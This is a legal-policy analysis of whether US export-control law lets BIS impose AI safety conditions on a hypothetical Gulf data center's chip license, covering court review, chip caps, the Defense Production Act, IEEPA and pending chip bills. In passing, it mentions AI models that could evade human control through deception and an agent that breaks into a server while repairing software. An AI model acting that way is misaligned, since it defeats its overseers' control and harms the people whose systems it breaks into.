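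A better version might read: "The recipient must notify BIS at least 60 days before it uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model on the licensed chips, counting every stage of that model's training. BIS may refuse consent only if it finds a substantial risk that the model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure. If BIS does not reply within 30 days, the training may go ahead." Both this wording and the clause it would replace are invented. The new version counts every stage because a company could otherwise stop at 9 × 10^25 operations and then continue training the same model in what it called a new run.

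Even this version might prevent little if the Gulf company's customers can already use an American model with the same abilities. BIS could answer that the American developer can monitor its users and cut them off, while BIS has no assurance that the Gulf company would do the same. That answer depends on the company, so BIS would have to look at the company's record as well as the number.

BIS would also need a way to find out about large runs, since it receives no data from the chips about what they are computing. A run on all 50,000 would be hard to hide because the rental customers would lose their capacity for two months. But the company could use half the chips for about 117 days and keep most of its customers. BIS could require usage logs, as the supercomputer safeguards did, and send someone to compare them with the electricity bills. It would need the host government's help for that.

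### Limiting the number of chips

BIS could avoid many of these problems by approving fewer chips. If it licensed 8,000 H200s instead of 50,000, the company would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations, even if it rented none of them to anyone else. With 2,000 chips, it would need about four years, which is how long a license normally lasts.

A cap on chips is legally safer than a cap on training runs because quantity is already part of every license application. BIS doesn't have to supervise research in another country or decide whether a large run is a separate end use. It already limits how many chips sellers may ship to China under its January 2026 rule, and it set caps for validated data centers in 2025. Enforcement is also simpler, because an American seller that ships more chips than its license allows is breaking US law.

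BIS would still need a reason that ECRA recognizes. It has announced a presumption of approval for the Gulf state, so the applicant could fairly ask why BIS was refusing 42,000 chips. An unexplained belief that large models are dangerous would not justify refusing chips any more than it would justify limiting training runs. But a refusal can rest on several ordinary concerns, including the risk that chips will go missing from a very large site, and BIS does not have to prove that any particular model would be harmful.

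The cap would slow the company's weather forecasts and its rental business along with its largest training runs. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, American sellers would lose about $1.3 billion in sales, and ECRA requires BIS to consider that kind of cost. Clause C would let the company have all the chips and would restrict only a few uses of them. BIS could therefore argue that clause C restricts trade less than the cap does, even though the cap has a stronger legal basis.

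The company could get around a cap by pooling chips from several places. If it had four data centers in the region with 8,000 chips each, it could link them and reach 10^26 operations in about three months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could deal with this by counting linked data centers together, as it does under § 744.24. It could also ask for notice of chip transfers. Its 2025 conditions for validated end users would have required some companies to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. Neither measure would help if the company bought the rest of its chips from a Chinese manufacturer, but clause C would have the same weakness once BIS had narrowed it to the licensed chips.

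BIS could combine a cap with some of the control it wants from clause C. It could license 8,000 chips now and invite the company to apply for more once the company could explain what it planned to train and how it had tested its earlier models. The company could use the chips it already had as it liked, and BIS would review the company's plans before each new delivery, while it could still block the delivery.

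## Who could sue and what a court would ask

A safety condition that exceeds what ECRA allows could still stay in force for years. Congress barred the usual kind of lawsuit against BIS, and in the kinds that remain, judges intervene only for glaring errors or constitutional violations. The companies with the clearest right to sue may also be reluctant to do so, because they need BIS's approval for their next shipment.

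### The exemption from ordinary court review

Most lawsuits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. The APA generally requires agencies to invite public comment on new rules. It also lets people harmed by an agency's decision ask a court to cancel it on the grounds that the agency misread its statute, ignored important evidence or failed to explain its reasoning.

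BIS is exempt from nearly all of the APA's requirements on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. The U.S. Code's *§4821. Administrative procedure* (2024) excludes the "functions exercised" under ECRA from those sections, with two exceptions. Both concern penalties for export and boycott violations, where the accused company can demand a formal hearing. They don't apply to a company that only objects to the terms of its license.

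The exemption goes back to the 1979 Act, which the National Academies described as the only major export control statute to shield the Commerce Department from APA review. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, called the exemption unnecessary and urged Congress to repeal it. Congress instead wrote it into ECRA in 2018, so a court is unlikely to treat it as an oversight.

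Companies can still bring constitutional claims, because courts don't read a statute as barring them unless its wording is very clear. But a company can't get ordinary review by relabeling a statutory claim as a constitutional one. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a claim that the President exceeded his authority under a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. The Gulf data center also has few constitutional rights to assert because it is foreign.

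### Ultra vires review

The other remaining route is ultra vires ("beyond the powers") review, in which the court asks only whether the agency plainly exceeded its statutory power. The leading case, *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), shows how plain the error must be. Congress had forbidden the National Labor Relations Board to put professional employees in a bargaining unit with other workers unless most of the professionals voted for it. The Board did so without a vote.

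The D.C. Circuit applied this standard to ECRA in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). BIS had accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and other equipment to barred recipients. FedEx argued that BIS could not punish a carrier for aiding a violation it didn't know about. It also asked for a less demanding standard of review, since Congress had withdrawn only APA review, not all judicial review.

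The court refused to apply the gentler standard because it would have restored much of what Congress had taken away. It held that a challenger must show that the agency "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand". The judges also gave BIS extra deference because the statute concerns national security and foreign policy, and they ruled against FedEx.

The difference from ordinary review is large, as some possible complaints about the invented license show:

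| Complaint | Under ordinary APA review | Against a BIS license condition |
|---|---|---|
| BIS never explained why it chose 10^26 operations | Could succeed | Almost certain to fail |
| BIS ignored evidence that the data center already tests its models well | Could succeed | Almost certain to fail |
| BIS stretched "foreign policy" to cover accidents | The court decides the best reading | Succeeds only if the error is extreme |
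| BIS charged a fee to review the application | Should succeed | Should succeed, because ECRA expressly bans the fee |
| BIS made an American operator endorse a political opinion | Should succeed under the First Amendment | Should also succeed |

### The Changji Esquel case

The case closest to a dispute over AI safety is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, which the D.C. Circuit also decided in 2022. Changji Esquel runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, the region where the United States accuses the Chinese government of imprisoning Uyghurs and forcing them to work. In July 2020, the Commerce Department added Changji Esquel and ten other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which bars most exports to the companies on it. The Department said that Changji Esquel used forced labor. The company denied this, petitioned the Department for relief, and then sued.

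The company argued mainly from the statute's text. ECRA requires the Secretary of Commerce to keep a list of foreign persons who pose a threat under § 4811(2)(A), the clause on weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and attacks on infrastructure. Human rights appear only in clause (D), on foreign policy. The company concluded that Commerce could not use the list to punish forced labor.

All three judges disagreed. They relied on the catch-all in § 4813(a)(16), which covers other actions "necessary to carry out" the Act. Protecting human rights is one of the Act's purposes, so listing abusers helps carry out the Act. Congress had required a list for the threats in clause (A), but it had not forbidden Commerce to add companies for other reasons. The company's own lawyer conceded that Commerce could probably have created a separate list of human rights abusers.

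Changji Esquel also relied on several rules for interpreting statutes. One is that when Congress names some grounds for an action, it implicitly excludes others. Another is that courts should not read a general power so broadly that it makes a specific one redundant. The court answered that such rules can settle a close case but cannot supply the clear prohibition that ultra vires review requires.

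The company also pointed to a pending bill that would have added serious human rights abuses to clause (A), and asked why Congress would need it if Commerce already had the power. The judges gave this no weight, because a bill that hasn't become law has no legal force. They also declined to examine whether Commerce had enough evidence of forced labor.

At an early stage of the case, the court refused to suspend the listing because it held that the company was unlikely to succeed. It made no final ruling on the merits.

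### What the case implies for a safety condition

The most important effect is on the infrastructure clause, where the word "specifically" limits coverage to deliberate disruption. A challenger could argue that BIS must not use its foreign policy authority to regulate the accidents that clause (A) leaves out. That is a serious argument about the best reading of ECRA, but it has the same form as the one Changji Esquel lost. Congress left accidents out of one clause but did not forbid BIS to address them under another.

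The case also makes the catch-all more useful to BIS than its wording alone suggests. Clause (A) would not support adding a foreign company to the Entity List for reckless AI development, but the D.C. Circuit has already let Commerce go beyond clause (A) for foreign policy reasons.

BIS should still be careful with the comparison, because ECRA names human rights but not AI safety. Adding a company to the Entity List is also a way of refusing it exports, and the judges did not consider whether BIS can approve an export and then direct how the foreign buyer does its work. They said only that Commerce's reading of the Act wasn't plainly wrong, not that it was the best one.

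A few limits in ECRA may be clear enough for a challenger to enforce, and the ban on fees is the best example. Another is the rule that BIS may act only for the Act's listed objectives, which would bar a condition unrelated to any of them. A duty to test a chatbot for wrong answers probably exceeds the Act, but BIS could claim a thin link to foreign policy, and that might be enough under this standard.

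### Whether *Loper Bright* changes this

Under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled that decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though Congress can still give an agency discretion within set limits.

BIS loses little from the end of *Chevron* deference, because it didn't need *Chevron* to win ultra vires cases. The D.C. Circuit had already held in the FedEx case that ultra vires review is harder on challengers than *Chevron* was. *Loper Bright* also rests mainly on the APA's instruction that courts decide all relevant questions of law, and Congress exempted ECRA from the section containing that instruction. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, argues that the end of *Chevron* is particularly worrying for agencies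 like BIS, which relies on broad terms such as "national security" when it adds companies to the Entity List. That concern would be well founded if BIS faced ordinary review.

The Supreme Court has not relaxed the standard since then. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), a year after *Loper Bright*, the Court described ultra vires review as strictly limited and repeated the D.C. Circuit's comparison of such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

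*Loper Bright* could still weaken the extra deference that judges give BIS on national security statutes. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar doubt about tariff laws, under which courts have traditionally given the President some deference. A judge might now read ECRA independently, conclude that BIS had misread it, and uphold the condition anyway because the mistake wasn't extreme. BIS would keep the condition but have a harder time defending the next one.

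The change matters more if the government has to go to court to punish someone. If the data center skipped the tests in clause A and prosecutors charged the American exporter with willfully helping it, the exporter could argue that the clause was never valid. A judge would probably have to decide that question without deferring to BIS. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial courts in civil enforcement cases generally decide for themselves whether an agency has read a statute correctly, unless Congress has provided otherwise. BIS would reply that ECRA's exemption does provide otherwise, at least in civil cases.

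Few companies would choose this route, because they would risk a large penalty on their lawyers' reading of a statute that courts have rarely interpreted. At the assumed price of $30,000 a chip, the Gulf sale is worth $1.5 billion, and a civil penalty could reach twice that, or $3 billion.

### The major questions doctrine and the tariff case

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it uses a power of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court has relied on this idea to reject the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans and a vaccine mandate covering 84 million workers. In both cases, the statute could be read broadly enough to cover what the government did, but the Court doubted that Congress had meant to grant so much power in such general terms.

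The major questions doctrine's reach into foreign affairs came up in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the Supreme Court decided on February 20, 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs on nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a President "regulate" the importation of foreign property during an emergency. The Court held, six to three, that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. The six justices in the majority disagreed about the doctrine, and The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) groups the nine justices into three camps.

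Chief Justice Roberts applied the doctrine, joined only by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett. He refused to exempt tariffs from it just because they affect foreign relations, since the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone. But he accepted that Congress may want to give the President flexibility in many matters of foreign affairs and national security, and left open how the doctrine applies to other powers.

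Justice Gorsuch went further in a separate opinion. He would apply the doctrine less strictly where the President has constitutional powers of his own, such as command of the armed forces. He would not relax it merely because a President uses a statute to influence other countries. This could matter for chips, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce.

Gorsuch also discussed *United States v. Curtiss-Wright*, a 1936 case about an export ban that lawyers often cite for broad presidential power in foreign affairs. He stressed that the law in that case was narrow. It let the President ban only weapons sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, and only if he found that a ban might help restore peace. A safety condition that rests on "foreign policy" in general has much looser limits.

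Justice Barrett, writing only for herself, treats the major questions doctrine as a matter of reading words in context. She doesn't require Congress to name every major power precisely, and would accept less obvious clues that Congress granted it. ECRA contains at least one, since it expressly allows "conditions or restrictions" on foreign persons.

Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, saw no need for the doctrine, so she did not have to decide whether foreign affairs are an exception. She noted that IEEPA's verbs and objects combine into 99 possible actions, and that none of the 98 besides the one in dispute raises revenue. Those 98 let the President restrict or control foreign commerce, and she thought import quotas and quarantines would fit easily among them. A license condition looks much more like a quarantine than a tax.

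Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He argued that the major questions doctrine should not extend into foreign affairs at all, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open*. Thomas wrote in his own dissent that Congress may hand over most of its powers, including those over foreign trade, without limit.

On these votes, only three Justices would be likely to demand especially clear authorization for a safety condition, and a challenger needs five. Barrett might find that authorization in ECRA. The count is only a rough guide, because the Justices were considering a tax, and Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, regards the doctrine's future as far from settled.

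Another part of the ruling had six votes and may be more useful to a challenger. The government had argued that a power to prohibit imports must include the milder power to tax them. The majority replied that a tariff differs "in kind, not degree" from a prohibition. A challenger could make the same argument against the broad reading of BIS's power to impose conditions, which treats a condition as a milder form of refusal. BIS could answer that Congress never mentioned tariffs in IEEPA but did mention conditions in ECRA.

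### One license or a rule for the world

The invented license looks minor because it covers one buyer and one order, and clauses A, B and C would cost a small fraction of the $1.5 billion sale. Roberts put the stakes of the Court's pandemic eviction case at nearly $50 billion, and cited the government's claim that agreements reached because of the tariffs could be worth $15 trillion. Conditions are also common in export licensing, and the government once closely supervised foreign supercomputers. If a court called this license a major question, it would have to say the same of many others.

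But if BIS puts the three clauses in every chip license, they would govern AI developers from Riyadh to Jakarta. An office that Congress created to control exports would then decide how those developers test their models and which models they may train. In the vaccine case, the agency's power to regulate dangers at work was not in dispute, but the Court objected when it used that power to impose a public health measure on 84 million people. A challenger would argue that a standard safety clause similarly stretches a power to control where chips go into a power to regulate artificial intelligence.

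Gorsuch's opinion lists clues that courts have used in such cases, and for a standard clause some favor BIS while others count against it. One is whether the government has found a new power in an old statute. ECRA dates only from 2018, but no known chip license contains a safety condition. Another is how the government has read the statute before. WilmerHale infers from BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act that the agency thought it needed new authority over remote access. Courts also consider whether the agency has the relevant expertise. BIS knows far more about smuggled hardware than about biology, although the Commerce Department's AI testing center could help. The last clue is the statute's wording, which is fairly favorable to BIS. The power to impose conditions is general, but Congress put it in the main list of licensing powers rather than in an obscure provision.

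BIS could argue that even a standard clause would fall well short of worldwide regulation, because most of Europe needs no license and any company can buy chips from another country. This argument is sound under the present rules but would have been much weaker under the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing.

BIS can lower its legal risk by imposing safety conditions case by case, on the largest data centers, with reasons specific to each one. If it put the same clause in every license, it would be asking a court to accept that a few general words in the statute grant it a broad power.

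A challenger would still face a conflict between two rules, because if the statute is unclear, the government loses under the major questions doctrine but wins in an ultra vires case. The Supreme Court does not appear to have said which rule prevails when both apply. A challenger could cite the tariff case, in which the Court decided what IEEPA meant without asking whether the President's error was extreme. The government would answer that Congress exempted ECRA, but not IEEPA, from the APA. That answer would probably persuade the D.C. Circuit, which has twice applied the strict ultra vires standard to ECRA. An American exporter could instead sue in its home district in California or Texas, where judges don't have to follow the D.C. Circuit.

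### Who has standing and a reason to sue

To sue in federal court, a company needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court order could relieve. It also needs a reason to pay for a lawsuit and antagonize the agency.

The exporter has standing, because the license makes it responsible for some conditions and it could lose deliveries if the recipient breaks others. But it has little reason to sue. The Congressional Research Service noted that if a seller persuaded a court that the government could not collect the 25 percent charge on chips for China, the government could respond by denying the licenses. It could respond the same way to a suit over a safety condition. If the tests in clause A cost the data center $5 million, an exporter that sued would be risking a $1.5 billion order to save its customer that amount.

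The threat of refusal is somewhat weaker for the Gulf license than for China, because the Gulf license has a presumption of approval and a sudden refusal would look like retaliation. But the exporter would have trouble fighting a refusal in court, since courts review a refusal as leniently as a condition. BIS could also claim that it would never have granted the license without the conditions, and ask the court to cancel the whole license or none of it.

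Companies that break a condition tend to settle, which also keeps the legal question out of court. FedEx settled with BIS twice, for $370,000 and $500,000, and each time gave up its right to challenge the settlement. It had to bring a separate lawsuit to contest BIS's reading of the law.

The data center has standing too, since all three clauses apply to it directly. Being foreign would probably not prevent it from bringing an ultra vires claim. Changji Esquel is a Chinese company, and the D.C. Circuit considered its arguments about the statute in full. If the data center sued before the chips arrived, it could lose everything it had ordered. After the last shipment it would have less to lose, though it would still want repairs and the next generation of chips. A suit is therefore most likely late in the life of the license, perhaps after BIS refuses consent for a training run on which the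 company has already spent heavily. BIS would then say that the company accepted the terms and took the benefit. That might make the judge less sympathetic to the company, but it wouldn't enlarge the powers Congress gave BIS.

A competitor, such as an American cloud company, might want to attack the license because it could lose customers to the Gulf data center. Courts often accept this kind of harm as grounds to sue when an agency lets a rival into the market. But the safety clauses don't hurt the company and may help it by slowing its rival. Striking them down would benefit the company only if the court canceled the whole license with them. The company would also have to find out what the clauses require, and ECRA keeps licenses confidential. A competitor could more easily challenge a safety term that BIS had published in a regulation.

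Shareholders are in an even weaker position. They usually can't sue the government over harm to their company, because the claim belongs to the company. They can sue the company's directors, and the Nvidia shareholders' request for records in Delaware could lead to such a case. A state judge might then have to decide what ECRA means. Neither the APA exemption nor the ultra vires standard would apply, because nobody would be suing BIS, but the ruling would not bind BIS either. Shareholders would also struggle to show a loss from a testing duty that the data center pays for.

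Someone who thinks the conditions are too weak has even less chance of winning in court. An advocacy group that fears dangerous AI has no injury that differs from everyone else's, and ECRA does not require BIS to impose safety conditions.

A ruling on BIS's power over installed chips may come sooner from a challenge to the remote access rule. A data center in Malaysia that earns most of its income from Chinese customers faces the February 2027 licensing deadline and could lose that existing business. If its operator sued, the court might have to decide how far BIS can control the use of chips after delivery.

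BIS could still avoid a court ruling by giving that company a license, which would probably end the case and leave the rule in place for everyone else.

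## When new legislation would be needed

ECRA leaves gaps that BIS cannot safely fill with careful drafting, mainly for accidents and for models with no connection to licensed chips.

Neither of the two other statutes that might seem to help would reliably bind a foreign data center. The main chip bills before Congress in December 2026 deal with who gets the chips and where the chips are, so they would not close the gaps either.

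### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the President direct American industry toward national defense. Section 705 lets the President collect information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". BIS has mostly used this power to survey industries that supply the military.

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to have the Commerce Department collect reports from developers of the most capable AI models. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the first demands went out by January 29, 2024. In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent rule based on section 705 of the act. The rule would have required American companies to report every quarter if they were carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. They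 would have had to describe the training, explain how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of their safety tests.

The models of concern in Biden's order included those that could evade human control through deception. BIS would therefore have received information about a danger that is not on ECRA's list of threats. But the proposal would only have required companies to report. It would not have limited the size of the models they trained or required them to run any tests.

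President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and BIS does not appear to have finalized the rule. The revocation left section 705 unchanged, so a later President could order similar reports without asking Congress. American developers might sue over such an order. The Institute pointed out that earlier section 705 surveys recorded an industry's state at one time, while the reports under BIS's rule would have continued indefinitely.

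The proposal would not have required the Gulf company in the invented license to report anything, because it covered only American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and individuals in the United States. Section 705 says "any person", but it may not reach foreign companies, because Congress wrote it to help administer a law about American industry, and courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise. The penalty would also do little to deter the operator of a large data center, since a willful refusal to report carries at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

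Title I of the Act seems more promising, because it lets the President allocate materials "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defense. The Institute discussed a scheme in which the government would allocate scarce chips only to companies that met safety requirements. The Institute thought this unlikely and called it an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act.

In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to stop companies from exporting masks and medical gloves without its approval, although the Institute wrote that the government had not used the power since the Cold War. The President can therefore restrict exports under the Act. But the agency was keeping scarce goods for American hospitals and did not try to control how foreign buyers used them. To control the general distribution of chips in the civilian market, the President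 would also have to find that they were scarce and essential to national defense. Concern that a Gulf company tests its models badly would not support that finding.

The Defense Production Act is probably in force today, but most of it expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense records a lapse from October to November 2025. Congress then extended the Act to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would add another five years, but the bill does not appear to have passed.

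National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* reports that on September 2, 2026, the President signed a stopgap funding law that also extended various expiring programs to December 11. The Defense Production Act was probably one of them. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that in October the President issued a new determination on oil refining under section 303 of the Act. Section 303 normally expires on the same date as section 705, so he could not have issued the determination if the Act had lapsed.

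### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) reaches foreign companies more easily. Once the President declares a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he may regulate or prohibit transactions under American jurisdiction that involve foreigners, such as a sale of American chips to the Gulf company. IEEPA also mentions licenses. Presidents used it to keep the export control regulations in force from 2001, when the 1979 Act lapsed, until Congress passed ECRA in 2018.

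In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed using IEEPA to regulate American cloud companies. The companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make sure foreign resellers did the same, and report any foreign transaction that could result in a large AI model useful for malicious hacking.

The proposal placed these duties on the American provider. If the Gulf company had rented chips in Texas to train such a model, the provider would have had to report it. The proposal would not have covered a model that the company trained in its own data center.

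Biden's 2023 order instructed Commerce to collect reports on AI training, but the customer checks were based on an order Trump signed in January 2021. Revoking Biden's order therefore removed the basis for only the reporting part of the proposal. Commerce does not appear to have finalized either part. It has since pursued a similar aim through export controls, which now require chip sellers to find out how foreign data centers screen their customers.

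The proposal relied on an emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over "malicious cyber-enabled activities" from abroad. This emergency might support testing a foreign model for hacking ability, but it fits accidents poorly, because an agent that breaks into a server while repairing software is not obviously malicious.

To use IEEPA for a license condition aimed at accidents, the President would need to declare a new emergency over dangerous AI systems built abroad. IEEPA requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" but does not require anyone to intend harm, so on paper it is a better basis for such a condition than ECRA's infrastructure clause.

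IEEPA would still be a poor long-term basis for licensing. An emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it, while a chip license normally lasts four years. The President may use the powers only against the emergency he has declared, so a routine testing program would invite the objection that nothing extraordinary was happening. Commerce's rules under IEEPA would also face ordinary court review, unlike its rules under ECRA. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Learning Resources* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs probably would not block a safety condition, because such a condition restricts trade without raising revenue.

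The President's power over chips already abroad is doubtful too. IEEPA covers the use of property only if the property or its user is subject to American jurisdiction. A foreign company running its own chips in its own country could dispute both. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials". The Institute thought it unclear whether that exemption protects model weights, which would matter if the government wanted to control what the company did with a finished model.

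### How the 2024 assessment has aged

In 2024 the Institute listed the existing authorities roughly in order of usefulness: the Defense Production Act, export controls, then emergency powers. That order made sense when Commerce was already demanding reports from American developers and had just proposed the cloud rule. The Institute was also considering oversight of all advanced AI, most of which American companies were building in the United States.

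Since then, the basis for the reports no longer exists and the cloud proposal has stalled, while BIS has greatly expanded its use of export controls. Export controls now clearly come first of the three for a foreign company that buys American chips, because the government already writes conditions for such companies under them but not under the other two.

The Institute also suggested putting safety terms in federal contracts. Courts generally uphold contract terms that a President orders if they have a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient purchasing. The Institute thought that safety terms in AI contracts would probably pass this test, and that contractors might also have to avoid dealing with companies that ignored the terms. These terms would affect the Gulf company only if it sold services to the US government or wanted business from a federal contractor.

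### What Congress has considered

Several bills would change the law on AI chips, but they mostly contain security conditions or outright bans.

The **Remote Access Security Act** (H.R. 2683 in the House and S. 3519 in the Senate) would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items in addition to exports, reexports and transfers, including by requiring licenses and punishing violations. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Two senators had earlier tried to attach it to the previous year's defense bill, according to Akin's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills*. It had not become law by December 2026.

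The bill would help BIS extend clause C to customers who rent the Gulf company's chips. It would add nothing when the company trains a model on its own machines, because nobody is using the chips remotely on another company's behalf.

The **ENFORCE Act**, a 2024 bill, would have let BIS require licenses to export AI systems that could threaten national security, and control how Americans work with foreign developers. Cremean gives the example of requiring American laboratories to carry out security checks before collaborating with laboratories linked to the Chinese military. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

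The ENFORCE Act addressed AI safety more directly than most chip bills, because BIS would have had to judge what a model could do before deciding whether the model needed a license. But the Act concerned models leaving the United States. The Gulf company builds its models abroad, so the Act would have applied to it mainly when it wanted an American model or American help.

Three measures now have a good chance of becoming law because congressional leaders have agreed to include them in the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2027. Eastland reported on December 4, 2026, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed one every year for 65 years, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

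The first of the three, the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447), would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The version introduced in 2025 also required license holders to report chips that had been moved, diverted or tampered with. BIS would learn from such a report that 400 chips had left the data center, but not that a model running on the remaining chips had attacked a bank.

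The second, the AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875 and S. 4456), has changed repeatedly. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service described a bill that would generally bar licenses for certain chips for China and other countries of concern unless Congress approved each license by joint resolution. In June, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) described a system that would treat these exports like foreign military sales. Congress normally has to vote to stop an arms sale, so if it did nothing, the chips could be exported under this system but not under the one described in March.

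In July, the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026), the bill's Senate sponsor, described an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips. For less advanced chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that a sale would not reduce American supply, break existing end-use controls or help unauthorized parties gain remote access. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a later draft with a permanent ban, while Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months. Both mention restrictions on remote access by Chinese companies, so this bill may enact part of what the Remote Access Security Act aims to do.

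The third, the MATCH Act (H.R. 8170 and S. 4281), covers chipmaking equipment. It would not directly affect a data center, but some of its drafting would be useful in a safety statute.

The **FRONTIER Act** (H.R. 9925) deals with AI safety directly and is not an export control bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting it to expand the reporting of safety incidents. She also wanted disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Unless Congress passes the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, she will have to reintroduce it.

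| Bill | Power or duty it would add | Status in early December 2026 | Tests of models, AI incident reports or training limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Licenses for remote use of controlled items | Passed the House only | None in Crowell & Moring's summary |
| ENFORCE Act | Licenses for exporting AI systems | Died in January 2025 | None in Cremean's account, though BIS would assess capabilities |
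| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips | Cleared for the defense bill | None; its reports concern chips |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans, certifications and a larger role for Congress | Cleared for the defense bill | None in the published summaries |
| MATCH Act | Controls on chipmaking equipment and its servicing | Cleared for the defense bill | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Duties on AI developers | Under revision in the House | Incident reports and audits |

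### Whether a bill proves that the power is missing

WilmerHale doubts BIS's authority for the remote access rule partly because BIS had first backed the Remote Access Security Act. A challenger could make the same argument against safety conditions if BIS asked Congress for a safety statute and then imposed the conditions anyway.

Courts usually give this kind of argument little weight, as the D.C. Circuit did in *Changji Esquel*, because a bill considered in 2026 is not reliable evidence of what a different Congress meant in 2018. The votes of 369 House members for the bill don't change that.

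A bill's failure is also hard to interpret. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990), the Supreme Court explained that a bill may fail for several reasons, including a belief in Congress that existing law already does what the bill proposes. Some members may also dislike the policy, or Congress may run out of time.

The recent history of chip bills supports the Court's caution. In 2025, Senator Banks sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. The Senate passed it as part of its defense bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version after Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, as Eastland recounts. In January 2026, BIS adopted the same core principles in its rule on H200 chips, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks. The bill's failure therefore reflected Nvidia's influence more than the limits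 of ECRA.

Congress also writes bills about powers an agency clearly has. The stated purpose of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* is to make BIS require licenses for certain chips. BIS already requires licenses for advanced chips going to China, but it can change its rules, and the bill's supporters want to make that harder.

BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act is likewise weak evidence that it lacked the power. An agency that thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning in court has good reason to ask for a law that would raise the chance to nearly 100 percent. The advice that BIS gave cloud companies from 2009 onward is stronger evidence, because BIS was telling them what the existing rules covered.

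Failed bills matter more in cases where an agency claims unusually large powers. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco as it was customarily sold. The Court noted that Congress had rejected bills to give the agency that power, but it relied more on several tobacco laws that Congress had passed while the agency said it lacked that power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court treated Congress's repeated refusal to enact a similar program as a reason against a climate rule.

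These cases would give little support to a challenge to a single license, because no chip bill that would have authorized AI safety conditions has failed. The argument would be stronger if Congress voted down a safety bill and BIS then put the same duties in every chip license.

The defense bill could matter more if enacted, because an enacted law is real evidence of what Congress wants. If Congress requires location tracking but doesn't mention testing models, a challenger could argue that Congress wanted only the conditions it listed. BIS could answer that a law about locating chips doesn't change its general power to impose conditions. BIS would have the stronger argument unless the final text makes the new conditions exclusive.

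### What an adequate statute would contain

A safety statute could be short because ECRA already gives BIS a licensing system, penalties, and the power to impose conditions on foreign persons. Congress would only need to add what is missing or unclear.

| Element | Gap it would close |
|---|---|
| A safety purpose that covers unintended harm | ECRA's listed threats fit accidents badly, so BIS must rely on foreign policy |
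| Authority over use after export | No court has decided whether BIS can regulate how a recipient trains models, and conditions can end with the underlying control |
| A standard for evaluations | A company may not know what a vague test requires, and BIS has no agreed measure of danger |
| Reach to foreign recipients | BIS can bind a recipient through a license, but has little basis for covering its models on other hardware |
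| Confidentiality, with room for warnings | Existing secrecy encourages reporting but makes it hard for other companies to learn from an incident |
| Court review | A condition that exceeds the Act can remain in force for years |

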